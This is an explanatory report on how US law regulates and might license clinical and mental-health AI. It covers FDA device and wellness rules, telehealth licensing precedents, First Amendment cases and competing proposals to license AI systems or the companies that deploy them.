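The FDA's wellness policy allows claims about relaxation, stress, sleep and self-esteem. A company may mention a disease only if experts generally accept that healthy habits reduce the risk of it or help people live with it. For example, a company whose app tracks sleep and exercise can claim that tracking them, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". The policy no longer applies if the company claims that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder.

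The risk test is mostly about physical harm. A product fails if it pierces the skin, if a surgeon has to implant it, or if its technology could hurt someone without specific controls. The FDA's examples of products that fail include sunlamps, lasers and electrical brain stimulation, but none involves harm from a conversation. A chatbot that encouraged a user to hurt herself would be dangerous, but the company that made it might not recognize its product in these examples.

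Most of the 2026 changes concern wearables. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the policy now expressly covers noninvasive products that estimate measures such as blood pressure or blood glucose, if people use the results only for wellness. This changes little for chatbots, which could already qualify by making modest claims.

The FDA warns that its wellness policy doesn't establish that any product is safe or effective. The agency also doesn't intend to examine low-risk wellness products to determine whether they are devices. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) says this leaves them to the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates them relatively lightly as consumer technology. The 24 experts interviewed for the paper disagreed about whether it is responsible to sell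 a chatbot that, like a nutritional supplement, promises little and poses little risk.

### One chatbot under three descriptions

If the company sells the conversational depression app as a wellness coach for stress and poor sleep, the app probably falls outside device law, as long as its advertising, its instructions and its own statements to users about its purpose describe only wellness uses.

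Now suppose the company sells the same model to psychiatrists. It reads a patient's record and gives the psychiatrist a ranked list of treatments for depression. The FDA's guidance describes a similar program, which ranks treatments by comparing the record with a database of clinical studies. The FDA classifies that program as a device because the doctor can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient. If the company supplied that information and the treatments' warnings, the program would probably be exempt, and the psychiatrist would answer to her state medical board for how she used it. The program could lose the exemption if it also analyzed the patient's voice, which Deoras said would probably count as analyzing a signal. An alarm for an immediate risk of suicide would probably not be exempt either, because the psychiatrist would have to act on it at once.

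If the company offers the app to patients as a treatment for depression, the app is a device, and the company should expect to need FDA authorization. A prescription doesn't change this, because the app still gives its advice to the patient.

The FDA's treatment of software depends on what the company claims and who receives the output, so the underlying model could be identical in all three cases. A licensing board would still have reason to investigate an AI wellness coach that had spent an hour treating someone's depression.

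### Approving updates in advance

A company that makes a significant change to a device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA, which is awkward for software retrained every few months. Since December 2022, federal law has let the company submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without another submission.

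In its December 2024 guidance on these plans for AI devices, the FDA recommends that a company list the modifications it expects to make, explain how it will carry out and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing protocol covers the retraining data, the results an update must achieve and how the company will release it. For example, the depression app's developer might get permission to retrain it monthly, as long as each version recognized crises at least as reliably as the previous one on a fixed set of test conversations. The developer couldn't use that plan to start treating teenagers, because that would change who the device is for.

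These plans partly answer the objection that product approval can't keep up with software that changes. They work best if the company controls the model and knows roughly how it will change. Many chatbots run on another company's general-purpose model, and if the supplier replaces that model, the chatbot's developer may be unable to show that the new model fits a plan written two years earlier.

### Has the FDA authorized a generative AI therapist?

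On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The agency asked the panel about a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression, then about riskier versions, including one available without a prescription and one for children. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*, experts wanted the FDA to distinguish products that consumers buy for themselves from prescription devices with clinical oversight, and to draw a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products.

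The FDA does not appear to have authorized any such device since. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, written for the mental health app company Veisund, Moen (2026) checked the agency's list of AI devices on September 29, 2026, and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among its 1,614 entries. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported more broadly that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The digital therapeutics the FDA authorizes are narrower. For instance, Motivista, cleared in July 2026, addresses some symptoms of schizophrenia and isn't conversational AI.

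Seeking FDA authorization can contribute to a product's failure. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that used rules to choose its replies, once operated in more than 120 countries. Cooper and colleagues report that it shut down while seeking FDA approval, partly because the agency hadn't worked out how to regulate it and partly because it was competing with language-model chatbots whose developers never applied.

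The FDA has since begun to look for a better approach. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says the paper contains 26 questions but sets no policy. One idea is to review a device before sale by testing its competencies, much as licensing boards examine people. Another is a "master file" for general-purpose models, which would let a supplier give the FDA confidential information once and let device makers refer to it in their own applications.

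The paper also proposes rating a device by how independently it acts and how much harm an error could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but opposes extending it to software that isn't legally a device. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), and as of November it had not yet issued the policy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA didn't address whether its existing legal powers would allow any of these ideas. An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would.

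### The FDA's attempt to vet the company

In 2017 the FDA started the Software Precertification pilot to test whether it could assess a software company once and then review the company's individual products more lightly. The agency chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung, Roche and the digital therapeutics maker Pear Therapeutics.

The FDA planned to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". A company that did well could sell some low-risk products without review and get faster reviews for others. In return, it would keep monitoring its products' performance and share the data with the agency. The plan resembles licensing in that the agency would trust the company and watch its conduct, though a typical medical board doesn't routinely collect data on every doctor's results.

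Critics doubted early on that the FDA had the authority for this. Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, raised the issue in a 2018 letter. The statute requires the agency to judge whether a device is safe and effective, and it has no provision for a trusted company to skip that step. The FDA therefore ran its tests through an existing route for new types of low- and moderate-risk device, but few of the participants' products were eligible. Using this route also creates a category that any later manufacturer can rely on, so the agency couldn't reserve the benefits for companies it had vetted.

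The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded in its final report that it couldn't practically adopt the approach under its current powers, so Congress would have to change the law. The pilot was too small to show whether well-run companies reliably make safe software, which makes it weak evidence against the idea. It is more useful as evidence about who could carry the idea out. States already license organizations such as hospitals and pharmacies, and a state legislature could create a license for companies that deploy clinical AI without waiting for Congress.

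### A bill that would require both permissions

Federal law requires drug prescriptions to come from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill Representative David Schweikert introduced that January, would allow an AI system to count as that practitioner if the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it as a device and the state had authorized it by statute to prescribe the drug in question.

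Under the bill, an AI system could prescribe only if both the FDA and the state allowed it. A state that opposed AI prescribing could block it by doing nothing, while a state that wanted it would have to wait for the FDA. The bill doesn't address supervision, the standard of care or who pays for a mistake, so each state would have to settle those matters itself. It went to a House committee, where a 2023 version had died, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

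One could infer from the bill that an AI system can't be a licensed practitioner under current federal law, since otherwise the law wouldn't need changing. The inference isn't conclusive, because legislators often propose bills to clarify existing law. Still, a company that relied on a state license alone would be taking a legal risk.

### Can a state license turn a device into a service?

The Cicero Institute thinks a state license could be enough for many systems. Its model bill calls autonomous clinical AI a professional service rather than a commercial device. One class of license would cover services whose lawful use doesn't depend on FDA clearance.

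The bill compares these services to laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself instead of selling as kits. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated such tests as devices, on the ground that they are professional services. An AI company could similarly argue that it doesn't sell software, because the program stays on its servers and the patient receives only a consultation. It could add that FDA regulations leave states free to license the medical professions.

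But a laboratory has trained staff who perform the test, and a separate federal law regulates its work. With autonomous AI, the software alone performs the service. The Cures Act is a bigger obstacle. Congress exempted decision support only if it advises a health care professional who can check it. That limit would make little sense if software advising patients directly were already outside device law. A state license probably wouldn't satisfy the condition, because the FDA defines a health care professional as an individual, and the model bill would license a company.

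A federal appeals court also rejected a similar argument about drugs in *United States v. Regenerative Sciences* (2014). A Colorado clinic had treated patients with processed cells from their own bodies, and it argued that this was the practice of medicine, which only the state could regulate. The court held that the processed cells were a drug and that the FDA could regulate them even though doctors were using them to treat patients. By the same reasoning, software can be a device while it is also practicing medicine.

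If an AI system is a medical device, a state can't excuse it from federal requirements, because federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. The Cicero Institute's bill partly accounts for this. It doesn't authorize anything that federal law expressly forbids, or the distribution of a commercial device in violation of device law. Those clauses protect the bill from an obvious legal challenge, but an applicant with a state license could still need the FDA's authorization. Under the current statute, a system that diagnoses or treats patients by itself seems more likely than not to need it.

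Preemption can also limit a state that wants to be stricter than the FDA. Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied this rule to block a patient's lawsuit over a catheter that had gone through the FDA's most demanding review. Preemption is much weaker for devices that the FDA clears because they resemble older ones, which is how most AI devices reach the market. If a state required an FDA-authorized therapy app to pass the state's own accuracy test, the developer would argue that the test was an extra requirement for a device, and the state would argue that it was examining a practitioner. The state's argument would be weaker the more closely its test resembled the FDA's review.

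The FDA could avoid much of this dispute by choosing not to enforce device law against systems that a state has licensed. Its TEMPO pilot already does something similar. It exempts selected digital health devices from certain premarket requirements while their manufacturers collect real-world data through Medicare. *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026) reported the first selection in July. A company operating on those terms would need the state to keep its license in force and the FDA to keep choosing not to enforce device law against it.

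## What does telehealth show about licensing advice given at a distance?

Telehealth is health care by video, telephone or written message. It forced states to decide which state's license a clinician needs when she advises a patient in another state. Almost any company that offers medical advice through a chatbot also advises people across state lines. States treat care as taking place where the patient is, so a remote clinician generally needs a license from the patient's state, even if she is licensed in her own.

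### The patient-location rule

Shannon MacDonald, a radiation oncologist in Boston, treats rare childhood cancers. She treated one patient, known in court papers as J.A., when he was 18 months old. He is now a teenager in New Jersey and has a scan every year because his cancer often returns. He was living in New York when an earlier scan showed an anomaly, and MacDonald could advise him remotely. New Jersey forbids her to do that without a New Jersey license. If J.A. crossed into Massachusetts and took the call in a parked car, she could legally give him the same advice.

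MacDonald joined a Pittsburgh neurosurgeon and several patients in suing New Jersey. *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* (2026), an August decision by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes what the state requires of out-of-state doctors. A doctor licensed in a state with similar standards doesn't have to retake the examination, but she must file an application, pass a background check and pay fees. The plaintiffs put the fees at $550 and the average wait at three months.

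The rule has a sensible basis. A state licenses doctors to protect the people inside its borders, and its board can discipline only those who hold its license. If a Massachusetts license were enough, a New Jersey patient with a complaint would depend on the Massachusetts board. But the rule is hard on people with rare diseases, who may find only a few suitable specialists in the country, and on specialists who might speak to one New Jersey patient a year.

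### In-person examinations and the Teladoc suit

Many states also used to require a physical examination before a doctor could treat someone remotely. In April 2015 the Texas Medical Board adopted a rule barring doctors from prescribing to patients they had not first seen face to face. A video call could count, but generally only if the patient was at a medical site with another health professional present. The rule threatened Teladoc, whose doctors mostly treated people by telephone.

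Teladoc sued the board in federal court under antitrust law. Most of the board's members were doctors, and the company argued that they were protecting their profession from cheaper competition. A judge blocked the rule that May. The judge later refused to dismiss the case, because the state hadn't supervised the board closely enough to make it immune from antitrust law. The board appealed and then withdrew its appeal.

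The Texas legislature ended the dispute in 2017 by removing the requirement for a face-to-face consultation before a doctor could treat a patient remotely, according to IMLA (2020), an association of local government lawyers. Teladoc then dropped its suit, so no court made a final ruling on whether the rule broke antitrust law or whether treating strangers by telephone was safe. A company that wants to offer AI care could also bring an antitrust suit against a hostile board, but if the practice act itself barred that care, the company would still need the legislature to change it.

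### What happened when states waived the rules

Almost every state relaxed its licensing rules for out-of-state clinicians during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the complaint in MacDonald's case, New Jersey let them treat existing patients remotely for any condition, and new patients for COVID-19, without a New Jersey license. It also waived application fees and offered qualified applicants a temporary license within 24 hours.

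Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues studied Medicare claims from the first half of 2021 in *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits Among Medicare Beneficiaries During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022). About 5 percent of the patients who used telemedicine had a visit with a clinician in another state. People who lived near a state border accounted for more than half of these out-of-state visits. In about three-fifths of all out-of-state visits, the patient had already seen the clinician in person. The licensing waivers seem mainly to have helped people keep doctors they already had. They didn't produce a national market in medical advice, perhaps partly because nobody would build a business on waivers that could end in a few months.

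The evidence on quality is weaker. MacDonald and the other plaintiffs alleged that New Jersey's two years of relaxed rules harmed no one, but the court didn't have to test that claim. A lack of known injuries is less reassuring if nobody was systematically looking for them.

Payment rules can limit access even if licensing rules don't change. Medicare's coverage of many telemedicine visits lapsed for 41 days in the fall of 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *DEA issues 4th extension of telehealth controlled substance flexibilities* cites a Brown University analysis that found a 24 percent drop in such visits over the first 17 days. Access to a licensed AI service could be limited in a similar way if no insurer would pay for it.

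### Two kinds of compact

States have also made permanent agreements, called interstate compacts, that make it easier to practice across state lines. The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which more than 40 states have joined, speeds up applications for separate state licenses. A doctor's main state checks her qualifications and background once and issues a "letter of qualification", which other member states accept in place of the usual application forms. According to MacDonald's complaint, this route costs $700 and takes weeks. The doctor still holds a license from each state, which she has to renew and which that state's board can revoke. If her main state revokes her license, the licenses she obtained through the compact automatically become invalid too.

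PSYPACT, the compact for psychologists, instead grants a privilege to practice. A psychologist licensed in her home state can get authority to treat people remotely in every participating state without a license from each one. Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, counts 46 jurisdictions that have enacted the compact, which is in effect in 43 of them. Nurses have a similar arrangement, with one multistate license that covers practice in roughly 40 states.

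A compact makes it easier to practice in another state but doesn't replace that state's rules on care. Illinois and Nevada both belong to PSYPACT, and both restrict AI in therapy. As Aldhalimi points out, psychologists who practice across state lines must now keep track of conflicting rules on AI. For example, a psychologist might let clients in her home state use a chatbot between sessions but have to turn it off for a client in Chicago.

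### Prescribing controlled drugs remotely

The federal government has its own rules for controlled drugs, which include opioid painkillers, stimulants and some sedatives. Ryan Haight, a California teenager, died in 2001 after taking painkillers he had bought online with a prescription from a doctor who had never met him. The 2008 act named after him generally requires a clinician to examine a patient in person before prescribing a controlled drug remotely.

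The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces these rules, suspended that requirement at the start of the pandemic and has extended the suspension four times. The latest extension, in the Federal Register, runs through December 31, 2026. According to the American Society of Addiction Medicine (2025), it lets clinicians prescribe Schedule II to V drugs, which include almost every controlled drug with an accepted medical use, to patients they have never met in person. The DEA issued it one day before the previous extension expired. The National Law Review reports that groups representing patients and providers have pressed for a permanent rule each time the suspension was close to expiring.

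The DEA finished two narrower permanent rules in January 2025, one for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, and one for patients of the Department of Veterans Affairs. The DEA (2025) says clinicians covered by either rule can keep using the temporary one, which has looser requirements. The permanent rules will therefore matter much more once the temporary one lapses. Companies have spent more than six years building services on a policy that the government keeps describing as temporary. Companies that rely on the FDA's enforcement discretion for AI software are taking a similar risk.

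### Cerebral and Done

Cerebral and Done, two online mental health companies, grew quickly while the rule was suspended. They sold subscriptions, and their licensed clinicians, many of them nurse practitioners, prescribed stimulants such as Adderall for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

Federal prosecutors said that Cerebral had encouraged improper prescribing, partly because patients who received stimulants were more likely to keep paying for their subscriptions. In 2024 the company agreed to pay more than $3.6 million to resolve the investigation. In the case against Done, another telehealth company, prosecutors said executives told clinicians to prescribe stimulants to people who didn't qualify for them, kept first appointments under 30 minutes and refused to pay for follow-up care. They put the total prescribed at more than 40 million pills. In November 2025 a jury convicted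 Done's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs.

Licensing failed here even though licensed clinicians wrote the prescriptions. A state board could discipline a nurse practitioner who prescribed carelessly, but the company could replace her and had no license of its own for the board to revoke. Her license gave her a reason to refuse a bad order, but the company's pay rules encouraged her to comply. The executives faced criminal charges only years after the prescribing began.

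In January 2025 the DEA proposed requiring some telemedicine platforms, as well as the clinicians who use them, to register with it. The agency could then withdraw the registration of a company like Done. The DEA still hadn't finished its permanent rules at the end of that year, when it extended the temporary policy again.

### May a state license advice?

Remote clinicians often only talk or write to their patients, and the First Amendment restricts the government's power over speech. Whether a challenge to a licensing law succeeds depends heavily on how strictly the court reviews it. Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a rule that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review requires only a reasonable connection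 to a legitimate aim, and the state usually wins.

The leading case is *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided 8 to 1 on March 31, 2026. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. The state prohibited counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but allowed them to affirm it. The Court held that, as applied to her, the law discriminated based on viewpoint and the lower courts should have reviewed it more strictly. It rejected Colorado's argument that her words were conduct because the state called them treatment.

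The decision leaves ordinary licensing less open to challenge than rules about what practitioners say. The Supreme Court noted that licensing laws have traditionally addressed practitioners' qualifications, and said that a state's interest in those qualifications doesn't entitle it to dictate practitioners' opinions. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral rule about speech in doctors' and counselors' offices would raise a harder question. Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, thought that states should be able to prohibit a harmful treatment even when it consists of words. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make other laws on medical practice harder to defend.

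A law that bars every AI system from giving therapy would favor no viewpoint, so *Chiles* doesn't settle whether it is constitutional. A law that let chatbots encourage only some choices about sexuality or gender would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

### New Jersey's license rule survives

Five months later, the Third Circuit considered how *Chiles* affected MacDonald's case. It agreed with her that medical advice is speech and that New Jersey's rule regulates it by content, since whether a speaker needs a license depends on what they say. Content-based rules normally face strict scrutiny, but the court decided that the long history of medical licensing called for a less demanding test.

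The court's history of medical licensing begins in 1518, when Henry VIII gave London's physicians the power to license their profession. Physicians then mostly observed and prescribed, and left manual work to surgeons and apothecaries, so the early licenses were largely permission to give advice. The court conceded that early American laws were weak and that states repealed most of them in the decades before the Civil War, but by 1898 every state required a license. The court also cited a 1943 New Jersey decision against a food-store owner who had diagnosed people's ailments. Under that decision, people without a license may join public debates about medicine but can't diagnose individual patients.

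New Jersey's licensing rule survived intermediate scrutiny because it placed a small burden on the plaintiffs. They were already licensed in their home states, and they complained only of some paperwork, several hundred dollars in fees and a few weeks' delay.

This reasoning only partly supports a state in barring a chatbot from medicine. States have long required a license for individual medical advice, which helps the state's case. But the burden on MacDonald was slight because she could easily get the license, whereas a company whose chatbot can't qualify for any license faces a complete ban on that use. The company could argue that testing or supervision would protect patients while restricting much less speech. A state would therefore have a stronger defense if it offered AI companies a realistic way to qualify.

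The historical argument is weaker for psychotherapy, where states have gone furthest in restricting AI. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court noted that the first bill to license counselors apparently passed only in 1976. But states can also argue that a licensing law doesn't depend on the content of speech. In *Brokamp v. James* (2023), the federal appeals court for New York used that reasoning in upholding the state's license for mental health counselors, since a counselor needed the license whether her client talked about his marriage or his favorite movies. The Third Circuit distinguished New Jersey's law from New York's but didn't say that *Brokamp* was wrong.

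### A veterinarian's emails

The strongest precedent for an AI company may be *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Ronald Hines, a retired veterinarian, answered emails from pet owners around the world, often for free. One woman wrote that her bird had removed the splint from its leg, and he explained how to make another. Texas fined him $500 and put him on probation for a year because he hadn't examined the animals.

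The court held that Texas was punishing speech and that its rule failed even intermediate scrutiny. The state's experts showed that a physical examination can reveal problems an owner would miss, but they couldn't identify any animal harmed by remote advice. The rule was also poorly suited to its purpose, since a veterinarian could satisfy it by visiting the place where an animal lived without examining the animal. On April 20, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Texas's appeal, according to *Texas Veterinary Speech II* by the Institute for Justice, which represents Hines. The ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the appeal doesn't mean the justices agreed with it.

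*Hines* and *MacDonald* conflict less than they appear to. Hines had a Texas license, so his case challenged the physical examination rule, not the state's power to license veterinarians. The courts differed more in what they expected the state to prove. If a court applied *Hines* to a ban on medical chatbots, the state would need evidence of real injuries, not just a plausible account of what might go wrong.

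A state could probably find more evidence against chatbots than Texas found against Hines, including the suicides and hospitalizations alleged in recent lawsuits. But harm from an untested companion chatbot would be weak evidence for banning a depression app that had done well in clinical trials. Illinois's law makes no exception for such an app, so the law could be hard to defend under the reasoning in *Hines*, though that case isn't binding in Illinois.

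### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

These cases all involved human speakers. With a chatbot, it is unclear whose speech is at stake. The company could claim that the output is its own speech, or that its users have a right to receive it.

Character Technologies tried these arguments in *Garcia*, the Florida case about a teenager's suicide. It compared its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". But she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, as Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports. The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE, a free-speech group, supported the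 request. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* argues that the First Amendment should protect AI output as it protects expression people create with other tools. The case later settled without resolving the question.

Other AI companies are making similar claims. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, cite OpenAI's defense in a suit over another teenager's suicide and a complaint in which xAI calls every choice in building its chatbot Grok an expressive act. They point out that OpenAI, in the same document where it invoked the First Amendment, also said it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. This is awkward for OpenAI but not strictly inconsistent, since the First Amendment protects plenty of inaccurate speech. In October 2026, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University was disputing the same defense in a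 federal suit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

No court appears to have treated a model's output as protected speech in a case about unlicensed professional advice. Even if one did, the company might still lose. MacDonald lost even though a human doctor's advice is speech. The patients who sued with her made their own First Amendment claims and also lost, which suggests that users' right to receive advice might not help a company much.

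Under these cases, some state chatbot laws are easier to defend than others. Utah's requirement that a chatbot disclose that it is an AI is probably the easiest, because courts generally review required factual disclosures in commercial speech less strictly. States also have a strong case against chatbots that invent license numbers, since fraud is a traditional exception to free speech protection. The Illinois and Nevada laws are the hardest to defend because they restrict the therapy itself, even when the chatbot discloses that it is an AI.

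### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The patient-location rule carries over fairly easily to AI. A state could require a license from any deployer whose system advises people there, wherever the servers are. The deployer would have to determine which state each user was in, as telehealth companies already do. It might object that the rule interferes with interstate commerce. The Third Circuit rejected that objection from MacDonald because New Jersey treats doctors inside and outside the state alike and the burden on the national market was small.

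Without coordination, a national AI service could need 50 licenses. A compact would reduce the duplication without requiring the single federal license some people have proposed. The physicians' compact seems a better starting point than PSYPACT, because each state would still issue its own license while one state did most of the checking. Automatic revocation would also make more sense for AI than for doctors, since a fault that Ohio finds in a model is probably present in New Jersey too. But the compacts for doctors and psychologists came after states had adopted broadly similar training and examination requirements. States have no shared examination for AI, and Illinois and Utah disagree on whether companies should be allowed to offer AI therapy at all.

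The Cerebral and Done cases are a strong argument for regulating the company. Done's executives had to pressure hundreds of clinicians, any of whom could have refused or reported them. A company with an autonomous prescribing system could raise its prescribing rate by changing the model, and only a few engineers might know. A license for the deployer could require it to report such changes and show the board how often its system prescribes each controlled drug.

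Telehealth's safety record carries over to AI much less well, because a licensed human still conducted each visit. Texas and Teladoc were arguing about how a doctor should examine a patient. The pandemic waivers and the compacts let states rely on one another's checks of the same kind of practitioner. If telephone consultations turned out to be as safe as office visits, that would be good evidence that a trained doctor can work without being in the room, but very little evidence about whether a chatbot can do the doctor's job.

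## Who or what would hold the license?

A telehealth company can rely on its doctors' licenses, but a company whose AI system treats patients without a doctor cannot. Some people who want to license clinical AI would give the license to the AI system, and others would give it to the company that offers the system. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organization, wants to keep medical licenses for humans. The choice determines who has to apply, who can refuse the application, and who loses something if the state revokes the license.

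### The AI system as a supervised practitioner

Bressman and colleagues would license the AI system itself, which they compare to nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as to doctors. A table of their scheme, published by Penn LDI, matches each stage of a clinician's career to an AI counterpart. Technical tests replace the national examinations, and a supervised pilot at an accredited "implementation center" replaces residency. Each hospital's AI committee would then decide which licensed functions to allow, much as hospitals now decide which operations a surgeon may perform there. The committee could switch the system off if its results fell below a set threshold.

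The developer would apply, ideally to a new federal "digital licensing board". Bressman and colleagues also describe a version that relies more on existing agencies. The FDA would assess each system before release, which would spare developers from applying in all 50 states. State medical boards would handle oversight and discipline, and a federal body would keep their standards consistent. This might be quicker to set up, but state boards have no power over software, so legislatures would have to grant it. Two boards could also reach opposite conclusions about the same system, and a patient in Ohio might lose access to a program still used in New Jersey.

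Formally, the system could lose its license, and a public database would list it among the disciplined models. But the developer would lose sales, and the hospital would lose a tool it may have come to depend on. In effect, the developer would hold the license under its product's name. Naming the system as the license holder doesn't settle who would take responsibility for treatment decisions that an AI generates, which Rittenberg and colleagues call a "thorny question" in their editorial.

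### A federal license for one system in one setting

Alon Bergman, a researcher affiliated with Penn LDI, and the physicians Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel also want to license the AI system, but they have more independent systems in mind. Their article *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, April 2026) emphasizes AI that sets its own goals, plans the steps and carries them out without human supervision. They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by developer fees. The office would draw on medical specialty boards and the organizations that accredit hospitals and residency programs to set its standards.

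In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians. A particular AI model would have to pass examinations and then work at the center under supervision. If it did well, it would get a license for a defined set of tasks there. It might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, for instance, but not prescribe without a clinician. The license would need renewal after a year or two.

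The license applies to a setting because, as Bergman puts it, "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". A 2026 executive order suggested voluntary federal review of some of the most powerful models before their release, and Bergman thinks this is the wrong level of review for autonomous clinical AI. That seems right, because the same model could be safe in a hospital where a nurse checks on patients every hour and dangerous in a clinic two hours from the nearest emergency room. Bergman also cites a widely used sepsis-prediction program from the medical-records company Epic as a warning that a vendor's good results may not hold for a hospital's own patients. Health systems should therefore test each tool locally, whatever license it has.

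Patients can learn more from a license for one setting than from a general one, but licensing each setting could be expensive. A developer with 2,000 clinics as customers might need 2,000 supervised trials, unless the office let similar clinics share a trial.

The authors want a statute instead of an executive order because federal certification would bind the states. Bergman would still leave scope of practice, supervision and enforcement to the states, and would discourage them only from certifying competence themselves.

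It is unclear how much a federal license would change in a state that opposes clinical AI. Illinois could accept that a federally certified system was competent at therapy and still not allow it to practice. Similarly, nurse practitioners take national certification exams, but some states let them practice independently and others require a physician's involvement. A federal license would save developers from repeated testing, but it wouldn't guarantee them a national market without a rule on scope of practice.

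### A license for the company

The August 17, 2026 version of the Cicero Institute's model bill would license "a corporate or legal entity" that operates clinical AI. A hospital or a developer that offered care directly to patients could apply. A doctor who uses exempt AI tools within her own scope of practice wouldn't need the license.

The company would apply to the director of the state's occupational licensing agency, who could also suspend or revoke its license. A nine-member board would advise the director. Four members would be licensed health care providers, one would represent the public, and four would have expertise in a field such as AI, ethics or patient safety. The governor would appoint the members and could remove any of them at any time. The state medical board would have no authority over the company and couldn't discipline a doctor merely for relying on a licensed AI service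 that was operating lawfully.

The director would normally have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If the director missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional license for up to 90 days, as long as a company official swore that it met the minimum requirements. This protects applicants from an agency that ignores them, but if the agency were understaffed, an AI system could start treating patients before anyone had finished checking it.

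Because a company can't perform some parts of licensing itself, the bill requires every licensee to name a "designated responsible official", who receives legal papers and certifies the company's reports. A company whose AI executes clinical decisions, with or without supervision, also needs a medical director, who must be a physician licensed in that state and oversees the system's clinical scope, safety protocols and procedures for passing cases to humans. One person can fill both roles. The state would check the criminal records of anyone in either role and anyone who owns at least 10 percent of the company.

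Neither of them would automatically be responsible for what the AI tells a patient. Under the bill, serving as medical director doesn't in itself count as practicing medicine in individual cases or create professional liability for the system's output. The medical board would keep its power over doctors' own conduct, so a medical director who ignored a series of injuries might still have to explain that to the board. But for an ordinary mistake by the AI, the company would be the only licensee to discipline.

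The bill also waives the old rule against corporations practicing medicine, but only as far as a company needs to hold the new license and bill for AI care. Many doctors are likely to resist even this narrow waiver. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that supports physician ownership and opposes some corporate ownership arrangements, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*.

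No state appears to have passed such a bill since the attempts in Idaho and Iowa failed, and most legislatures next meet in January 2027. More of them could then consider a nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, posted by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills with conservative state legislators and businesses. ALEC posted it as a member's draft, which isn't an endorsement, and removes drafts that don't become official policy.

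### Only humans

Doctors in the AMA have treated these proposals as a threat. In March 2026, physician Roxanne Tyroch submitted a resolution, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice. It cited the Cicero Institute's bill, the Healthy Technology Act and Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals. Tyroch wanted the AMA to draft model legislation declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The resolution also called for legislation to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". The FSMB seems an odd target, since it doesn't issue licenses and a legislature could create one for AI without its help.

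The policy that the AMA's House of Delegates adopted in June was less definite about licensing. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that it grew out of a request from the Texas Medical Association. The AMA will lobby for laws that require clinical AI to work under the treating physician's direction and to have auditable evidence of safety and efficacy. The AMA's summary describes AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, but the delegates also told the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous and semiautonomous AI.

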